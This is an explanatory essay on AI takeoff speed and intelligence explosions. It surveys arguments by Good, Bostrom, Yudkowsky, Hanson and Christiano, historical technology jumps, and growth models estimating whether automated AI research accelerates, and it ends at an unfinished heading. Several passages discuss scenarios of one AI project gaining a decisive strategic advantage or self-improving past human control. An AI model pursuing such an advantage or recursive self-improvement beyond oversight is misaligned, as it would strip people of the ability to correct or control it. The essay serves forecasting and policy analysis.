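# How fast AI could advance after reaching human level, and whether public warnings of catastrophe help or hurt

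## What is AI takeoff, and what would count as fast?

AI takeoff is the period between the arrival of AI about as capable as people and AI far more capable than that. It hasn't happened yet, and writers have considered scenarios lasting from minutes to centuries. How long it would take bears on whether telling the public that AI could cause a catastrophe does more good than harm, which AI researchers have disputed since about 2010.

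The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought this was mostly good news. "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," he wrote, though he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

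As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an explosion requires one AI system to build a better one, which builds a better one again, and so on. Good's premises don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. A machine that needs ten years to design a successor one percent better than itself would satisfy the premises without causing an explosion. Most of the modern argument about takeoff is about the size of each improvement and the time it takes.

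AI takeoff is the period between human-level AI, which can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence, which is far better than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Neither boundary is sharp, and small changes in wording move the forecast dates a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, discusses a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound similar, but the second also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

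Current AI systems are also ahead of experts at some things and behind them at others, so there may never be a day when everyone agrees that human-level AI has arrived. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites AI systems that, without help, beat human experts on an AI safety research problem. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

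### Three meanings of "fast"

People who expect a fast takeoff have meant at least three different things: that the takeoff will take little calendar time, that AI will jump past human level with no stages in between, or that one project will get far ahead of everyone else. Someone can believe any one of these and reject the other two.

If AI progress is continuous, each system comes shortly after another that was almost as good. If it is discontinuous, the best system might be well below human level one week and well above it the next, perhaps because somebody found a single missing insight. Continuous progress can still be very fast. If some measure of AI ability doubles every month, it never rises by more than about 2.3 percent in a day, but after a year it is 4,096 times higher. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the point with Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though every point on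 it is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Discontinuous progress can also be slow overall. AI could leap overnight from just below human level to just above it, then take fifty years to become superintelligent.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped popularise "slow takeoff" as a name for continuous takeoff, but many readers took it to mean a takeoff that lasts a long time. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained about this in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon argues that in a smooth takeoff, middling AI systems already help build better ones, so the whole process may finish sooner than it would if AI contributed nothing to AI research until the last moment. Raemon also worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and relax, which seems a fair concern. In what follows, "fast" and "slow"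 refer to calendar time unless stated otherwise.

The usual term for an overwhelming lead by one project over the others is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". As Ord notes, faster progress in calendar time does help the leader. If a rival is three months behind and capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by about 19 percent. If capability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable as that rival.

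But a factor of eight may not be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) divides progress into many capability levels and argues that AI at a very high level might overwhelm an opponent who has only today's systems, but not an opponent one level behind. A rival could also catch up by stealing the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it had the skill to use them. So a short takeoff could end with several groups each controlling a superintelligent system.

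### How to measure it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead called a takeoff of months fast and one of years slow. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow on theirs, though it would feel very short to most governments.

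Christiano proposed a test in 2018 that uses world economic output and avoids having to say when AI reaches human level. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. The idea is that in a slow takeoff, moderately powerful AI would visibly transform the economy for some years before extremely powerful AI did. If output went straight from doubling every twenty years to doubling in one, takeoff would be fast.

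In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts found two past episodes that may have failed Christiano's test, both before 3000 BC. The earlier was around the beginning of farming. In the later one, between 4000 and 3000 BC, world output doubled in a thousand years, though it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. Estimates for that era are rough. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow under the test. In the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, put the doubling time of the world economy at 223 years around 1820, 83 years around 1870 and 33 years around 1913. Each doubling time is between a third and a half of the previous one. A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would therefore be a sharper break with the past than steam and electricity were.

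*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve at a steady pace and still fail the test, which is one good reason not to rely on output alone. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of the economy and its output quadruples every year, while everything else stands still. After four and a half years, total output has grown to only one and a half times its original size. It then doubles within a year, without a four-year doubling first, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

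The more serious objection is that people might lose the ability to change the outcome before economic growth speeds up at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, and Davidson accepted much of it. Davidson's report separates the takeoff of capabilities (what AI systems can do) from the takeoff of impact (what they have done to the world). Regulation or a shortage of machinery could hold back impact for decades after capabilities had risen sharply, or a long period of little impact could end very suddenly.

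Davidson prefers to measure takeoff by AI's capabilities, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that an organisation which made it a priority could finish the engineering within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Summaries, including Astral Codex Ten's, often change this to "20 percent of jobs", but a single job can include both cognitive and physical tasks. When a plumber fixes a leak, inspecting it and deciding what to do are cognitive tasks, but turning the wrench is not.

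Davidson's measure mostly covers the period before Bostrom's takeoff, because it ends when AI can do every cognitive task, which is about the human level where Bostrom's measure starts. In 2023, Davidson estimated that this period would last roughly three years and that superintelligence would follow one to twelve months later, so quoting only one figure can make the same forecast sound slow or alarming. A more recent measure runs from an "Automated Coder", a model that automates the engineering side of AI research, to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates this would take 18 months if developers go at full speed.

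### What AI progress is made of

Estimating how long takeoff would last requires some account of where AI progress comes from. The main inputs are computing power, data, algorithms and the people who improve them.

Computing power, or compute, means chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. A developer uses it to train new models, serve customers and run research experiments, so more compute for one leaves less for the others. In the AI Futures Project's model, a developer at full speed puts half of its compute into research on capabilities and 5 percent into safety. Models learn from data, which includes text from the internet, demonstrations by experts and, increasingly, the models' own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Algorithms are the methods for turning compute and data into a capable model, and a better algorithm needs less compute or data to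 get the same result. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every four and a half months.

Gains in compute and algorithms multiply each other, which is why AI has improved faster than chips have. A developer that doubles its chips while halving the compute it needs for a given result can do four times as much as before.

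The most important input in Good's argument is researchers, who devise better algorithms, write code, and run and evaluate experiments. Leading companies employ thousands of them, and hiring and training more takes years. If AI can do this work, the supply of researchers starts to depend on the quality of the AI, which in turn depends on the research. Chan and colleagues expect this feedback loop to run fastest in software, because a company can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately, whereas factories take time to produce better chips. Whether the loop would speed up or slow down is contested.

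### Steady doublings and shortening ones

Chan and colleagues describe the AI progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". Steady progress in this sense usually means exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals. Such growth can be fast or slow, depending on the doubling time. An intelligence explosion requires each doubling to take less time than the one before.

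Ord retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. At the time, human engineers doubled computer speeds about every two years. Suppose AI takes over their work. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The table compares this with computer speed that keeps doubling every two years.

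| Doublings completed | Speed (start = 1) | Years elapsed, steady doublings | Years elapsed, each doubling half as long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |

The columns are practically indistinguishable for the first two years. By the end of the fourth year, the right-hand column has doubled infinitely many times, which is impossible, and Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models believes it. Chips have physical limits and each new generation takes time to build, so the doubling times must stop shortening at some point. How far the process gets before then is what matters in practice, because growth that eventually levels off can still produce a very large gain, such as a thousandfold increase.

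Solomonoff's halving is also an extreme case. Chan and colleagues work through a less extreme one, assuming that AI does all AI research and nothing else slows progress. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, compared with more than 40 if each took 4.5 months.

### Why the length matters for warnings

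Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected that in a slow takeoff, concern about AI would spread through society until it matched or exceeded concern about climate change, and the total amount of safety work would grow, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. Researchers would also know by then what kind of system they were dealing with, so each hour of work would be more useful. A fast takeoff would leave little time for these changes, so people would have to rely on the safety work they had already done.

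The same reasoning applies to public warnings. If takeoff lasts decades, people can wait for firmer evidence and give a much better-informed warning later. If it lasts months, an early warning may be the only one anybody can act on. Chan and colleagues point out that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, and conclude that governments have to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins.

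*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that even in a long takeoff, a jump in capabilities could carry AI past the existing safeguards all at once. Much of the acceleration could also happen before outsiders have evidence of it, because AI companies use their newest systems internally first.

Suppose a safeguard takes three years to go from first proposal to working rule. If takeoff lasts 18 months, having the rule in force when it begins requires people to start arguing for it three years before human-level AI exists, when there is little evidence and their audience has other concerns. If takeoff lasts ten years, they can start when human-level AI arrives and still have the rule in force seven years before takeoff ends.

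## Why did some thinkers expect a sudden jump and others a gradual rise?

People were arguing about takeoff long before any AI system could help with AI research, so they had no data and reasoned from the evolution of the human brain, nuclear reactors, economic growth and the history of inventions. Much of the dispute is about whether AI that falls slightly short of transforming the world would already be very useful, or would be nearly useless until it passed some threshold.

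### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at length for a sudden jump in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and illustrated the question with a nuclear reactor.

In a pile of uranium, neutrons split atoms, and the splitting atoms release more neutrons. Let k be the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

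Yudkowsky thought better code and rented computers would be enough to take an AI far past human level, so it would not need to wait years for new chip factories. He was very unsure how long this would take and allowed for anything from seconds to years.

Yudkowsky's evidence came from evolution, not the reactor. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the step from our small-brained ancestors to us took roughly five million years of ordinary mutation and selection. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the one before, evolution should have slowed down along the way, and he saw no sign in the fossil record that it did. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra intelligence had stopped being worth the energy it used, a more efficient brain design would have let our ancestors save energy by shrinking their brains, but their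 brains grew.

Natural selection worked on those brains from outside, with fairly steady pressure. An AI that redesigned itself would get better at doing so as it became smarter. Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck, as every one had so far, or to break through and accelerate, with few cases in between.

The best objection to the comparison with chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky discussed at length, is that people owe most of their advantage to a one-time change, the invention of language. No single brain could get to the Moon, but language let people pool what they knew across millions of minds and thousands of years. Yudkowsky replied that people may have only just crossed this threshold, since AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. The printing press also had huge effects long after people had speech and writing. But he conceded that growth records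 can hardly settle whether such gains are over. The comparison does show that a fairly small change in a brain can have enormous consequences, but it is much weaker evidence that AI developers will stumble on a change like that.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reduced the question to one equation, which *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

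Optimisation power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise in two stages. First, a promising system would attract more people and money. Later, the system would do most of the work of improving itself, so each gain would add to the effort.

He also saw reasons why recalcitrance might be low. There could be a "hardware overhang", meaning the world already had enough computers to run a much larger version as soon as the software worked. There could also be a "content overhang", a vast amount of human writing that the system could absorb once it could read well.

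Simple algebra shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Because the system does the work itself, we can assume the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I.

- If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out. Intelligence grows by the same amount each year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.
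- If recalcitrance falls in proportion as I rises, the rate of change is proportional to I², and each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example.

Under this assumption, showing that recalcitrance won't rise is only enough to predict steady doublings of intelligence. An intelligence explosion also requires recalcitrance to fall or effort to grow faster than intelligence. Researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence for checking whether either condition holds. Later growth models instead use a quantity they can estimate, such as how much AI labour a fixed amount of compute yields.

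*Superintelligence 6* raises the criticism that the overhangs seem to be mostly gone already and can happen only once anyway, so the argument depends on rising effort. That criticism has held up, since developers now train their models on much of the public internet and buy advanced chips about as fast as factories can make them.

### Hanson's many small tools

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could improve so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. They argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. Their later book collects the exchange, known as the "foom" debate after a nickname for a sudden takeoff.

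Hanson thought this very unlikely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic fields can often be reduced to a few simple ideas, but living things and industrial economies improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to be like them. If so, a single project can't invent everything it needs and has to use tools from thousands of other firms, which are improving too. Hanson also reads the research on human origins differently from Yudkowsky. He thinks language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its basic design.

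Hanson's gradual takeoff would still feel fast. He expected the world economy to double every one to twelve months once computers could do human work. He was thinking mainly of software copies of scanned human brains, which now look much further off than other kinds of AI. His picture was gradual because the whole economy would speed up together.

Yudkowsky replied that all the economic growth in history had come from the same kind of brain. People invented farming, science and computers, but they couldn't use these to speed up their own neurons. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours could fit the time between Socrates and Alan Turing into 21 hours, so it would be odd to expect them to need the usual year and a half to double the power of a computer chip. This is a strong argument against projecting old growth rates into the future. It is weaker support for the idea that one project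 would pull ahead, because if many firms had fast minds, they would all speed up.

### Christiano's slightly worse version

Ten years later, Christiano (2018) gave a new argument for the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would itself change the world enormously. Similarly, before any AI is great at improving itself, AI that is mediocre at it will already have sped up research somewhat.

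Much of the argument for a gradual rise is about money. Christiano reasoned that if it would be worth spending some sum on an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much six months earlier on a weaker one that could transform the world and earn huge profits in the meantime.

Chimpanzees seem to count against this view. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and people about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science, so an easy improvement in that skill could go unused for millions of years. AI developers are trying to make useful systems and would look for such an improvement straight away. Astral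 Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but few companies make that mistake.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, criticized Christiano's answer but became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff. Christiano's answer seems to weaken the analogy considerably, although developers can only look for improvements they have thought of.

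Yudkowsky argued instead that general intelligence might depend on a missing insight. He noted that the Wright brothers did not first build an aeroplane a fifth as fast as their successful one, and that a year before Bitcoin no cryptocurrency had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano thought that single insights had mattered less in AI, and would matter less still once many well-funded teams were competing. Yudkowsky objected that this assumed investors would recognise the right path. Even in an AI boom, he thought, somebody might spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

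He also rejected the step from mediocre to great self-improvement. A reactor with k at 0.999 is almost identical to one with k at 1.001, yet the reaction dies down in the first and keeps growing in the second. Astral Codex Ten doubts the comparison because neutrons disappear, whereas an AI that finds one improvement a year still has last year's improvement. But later discoveries may be harder to find, so there could still be a dividing line between research that speeds up and research that slows down.

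In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, AI has a larger impact earlier than it would in a sudden jump, which surprises many readers. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way. With a gradual takeoff, weaker systems have already transformed whole industries by 2038, while with a sudden jump the world of 2038 could look fairly ordinary. This conclusion holds only if both scenarios have the same end date. Yudkowsky objected that the date isn't fixed, and that people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect superintelligence later. Their forecast may well put the large effects further from today.

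### How often technology has jumped

Christiano assumes that technology rarely advances in sudden jumps. AI Impacts tested this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). The researchers gathered historical data on 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings and the strength of explosives. For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the old rate it represented. If something had been improving by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

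Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. They had 88 such jumps altogether, including 39 of at least a century. But many of the older trends were so patchy that a surprising point meant little. The researchers judged that only 14 of the jumps of a century or more were clear breaks from a clear trend, and ten events caused all 14.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
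|---|---|---|---:|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
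| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Transatlantic flight is perhaps the most instructive example of a sudden jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they reached that range, all their earlier gains in speed became useful for the crossing at once. An AI that can do most of a job but still needs a person for one step could produce a similar jump when it learns to do that step.

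How early the *Great Eastern* was depends on the curve used to describe growth in ship sizes. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But the sizes of British warships fit an accelerating curve better, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will see fewer jumps in the same data.

About a third of the trends had a clear jump, equal to a century or more of progress. That is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends in which they suspected a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a rough figure of 4 technologies in 50, and adds that even this may be too high. Among the researchers' trends, jumps were much more common in features such as the size of a ship (4.6 per trend) than in other measures (0.7). This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother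 in whatever people are really trying to improve, though Grace leaves that question open.

The study included two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither had a jump worth ten or more years of progress. But ten years of progress is a lot in a field that moves this fast, and a jump worth three years could still catch governments unprepared. AI Impacts separately reviewed the reasons for thinking human-level AI would be an exception and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

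### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) spent several hours in a chat room looking for predictions on which they differed. This was harder than they had expected because, according to Astral Codex Ten, both expected steady growth, though Yudkowsky expected it to last only until everyone suddenly died.

They did differ about how much would be spent on AI. Christiano put worldwide spending on AI research and development at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something like trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky said his view made this nearly impossible, because regulation would keep AI from earning enough in housing, medicine or transport to justify that spending. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres and chips, which is short of trillions but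 much closer to what Christiano described.

Christiano also guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two. At Christiano's rate, income would have been at most about $160 million by 2025, but by then AI coding tools were earning more than $1 billion. The tools did improve through a long series of versions, though, as he had said they would.

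His forecast about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, went badly. He expected competitors to reduce its profit margins and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. Its rise doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky, who had made no forecast of his own, but it suggests that a leader can keep its advantage for years in a well-funded industry with many rivals.

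Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe, while Yudkowsky expected growth to stay around 5 percent until the catastrophe. Apart from the rebound after the pandemic, growth has been about 3 percent, which so far fits both views.

The two also disagreed about how quickly AI would pass through the human range. Christiano expected AI in each field to improve gradually until it matched people, and then to take about a year to become twice as useful. Coding has roughly followed this pattern. Models took years to go from writing a few usable lines to finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day.

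Some months later, they found they could bet on whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely than his opponent did. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That was impressively early, but it is weak evidence about takeoff, since an AI could get there by small steps or by a leap.

Readers of the debate moved somewhat towards Yudkowsky. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's test fell about 4 points, to 69 percent. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

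### Which premises have held up

AI progress from 2018 to 2026 best supports Christiano's claim that worse versions come first. Each generation of models was useful enough to pay for some of the next, and chatbots didn't go suddenly from useless to able to do everything. Several companies also stayed close to one another in capability. This record counts against the version of Yudkowsky's story in which a small team makes the decisive discovery while the rest of the world is barely interested in AI.

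Hanson did worse at predicting how AI systems would be designed. He expected broad ability to come from many specialised tools, but a single language model can write code, translate and answer questions about law. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of how their predictions turned out, adds that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and discard the old one, which would have been very surprising on Hanson's view. The same commenter credits Hanson with seeing that AI would depend heavily on human knowledge, since language models learn from human writing. That point has become less clear as models learn more from their own attempts at problems.

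It is still hard to say whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. But both models use the transformer, a fairly simple design from 2017, and much of the gain came from running it with far more compute. Neither side quite expected progress to come from one insight combined with a great deal of money and engineering.

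Yudkowsky had a stronger case when he warned that AI's abilities can change suddenly even when a measure of its progress improves smoothly. Astral Codex Ten reports an argument about GPT-3, which roughly continued the existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. A forecaster could have predicted that trend correctly without knowing which new skills would appear or when. For example, they might not have known that the next model would be able to write working programs.

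*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that AI safety researchers have lost confidence in a sudden jump without giving up their other basic assumptions. That seems a reasonable response to the evidence. The premise that matters most to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, that an AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without more people or chips, has not been properly tested. People have directed the research and companies have kept buying more compute, so nobody has yet seen how fast AI would progress without human direction and added compute.

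## If AI takes over AI research, does progress speed up or fade?

Once AI does the research, better AI adds to the supply of researchers, but each improvement also tends to take more work than the last. A software intelligence explosion would be driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It can happen only if the growing supply of researchers outweighs the growing difficulty.

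Economists have a standard equation for this kind of problem, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe research across a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, meaning how much a fixed amount of compute can achieve. If this year's models need a third as much compute as last year's to perform equally well, A has tripled. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and E is the amount of research labour. For simplicity, the equation leaves out any shortage of compute or data.

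The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 41 percent faster, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality, E^λ ÷ A^β. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve, so its progress would fade. AI companies have avoided this so far by hiring more people and buying more compute.

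### What full automation changes

Once AI can do every task in AI research, the amount of research labour depends on the quality of the software. This is clearest when an improvement reduces the compute needed to run AI. If a model needs half as much compute as before, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so research labour (E) doubles when software quality (A) doubles.

Other improvements make each AI researcher more capable without adding to their number. Chan and colleagues assume that these also raise research labour in proportion to A, though they call the assumption "potentially questionable". In both cases E is a constant multiple of A, and the equation becomes:

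dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β+1)

where c is a constant. The growth rate is now c × A^(λ−β), so everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is exactly 1, software quality keeps doubling at regular intervals, and if r is below 1, the doublings take longer and longer. The power of A in the equation, λ − β + 1, is the growth exponent, p. Solomonoff's example, in which each doubling took half as long as the one before, has a p of 2.

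*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold between progress speeding up and fading with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress is then fading, because each doubling takes longer than the last.

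If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over one month, and in theory the process reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### Seventeen months, or a slow fade

Chan and colleagues' example of steadily shortening doublings comes from putting numbers into this equation. They averaged estimates for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

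Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Starting from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, these take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI would make a year's worth of progress, at today's pace, in about five weeks.

A fairly small change in λ reverses the result. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and compares three values of λ, which are 1.40, exactly β, and slightly below β.

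| Doublings completed | Software quality (start = 1) | Months elapsed, λ = 1.40 (r ≈ 1.39) | Months elapsed, λ = 1.01 (r = 1) | Months elapsed, λ = 0.90 (r ≈ 0.89) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 56.0 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 18.3 | 54.0 | 85.0 |

With λ at 0.90, each doubling takes about 8 percent longer than the last, and after nine doublings progress is half as fast as at the start. For most of the first year, though, an outside observer would struggle to tell the three cases apart. By the time the difference was obvious, perhaps after six doublings, the accelerating case would be less than four months from the point where the equation gives infinite progress. Real progress would hit some limit first, but nobody knows how far off that limit is.

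The 17-month figure also depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would have to become more productive as the field grew. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to determine either exponent, and hope only that the ratio is about right. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ to 0.5 fits the evidence about r equally well, but each doubling then takes 91 percent as long as the last, and progress needs about 44 months, instead of 17, to become ten times faster.

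### Measuring r before automation

Researchers can estimate r from a period when people did the research. Suppose software improved at a constant rate while the problems got harder. Research effort must have grown just fast enough to make up for the difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software quality. Rearranging gives:

r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

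If effort doubles every year and software quality doubles every eight months, r is 1.5.

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Estimates for the US economy as a whole are only about 0.25 to 0.32, so research effort seems to yield much more in software than elsewhere.

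Eth and Davidson looked at AI more directly, collecting estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient. For image recognition, the compute needed for a given result had halved every 9 to 16 months. For language models, the compute needed for training had halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running them had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling roughly every six months.

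They then compared software progress in several fields with growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a later comparison of such estimates, lists their range for r as 1 to 4. On this evidence, diminishing returns are real but not strong enough to stop progress from accelerating.

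Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models, computer vision (software that interprets images) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research labour, because nobody has counted everyone whose work improved these systems. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They estimated r from these figures using a statistical method that starts from deliberately vague assumptions.

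The central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend below 1, so the data in those two fields are compatible with progress that fades.

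They also estimated r without counting papers, using OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its staff doubled about 1.2 times a year and its spending on compute about 1.9 times a year. Weighting compute at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives about 1.7 doublings of research input a year. The efficiency of language models doubled about 1.6 times a year over the same period, which puts r at about 0.96, half the estimate from counting papers for the same kind of AI.

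### Why the estimates could be wrong

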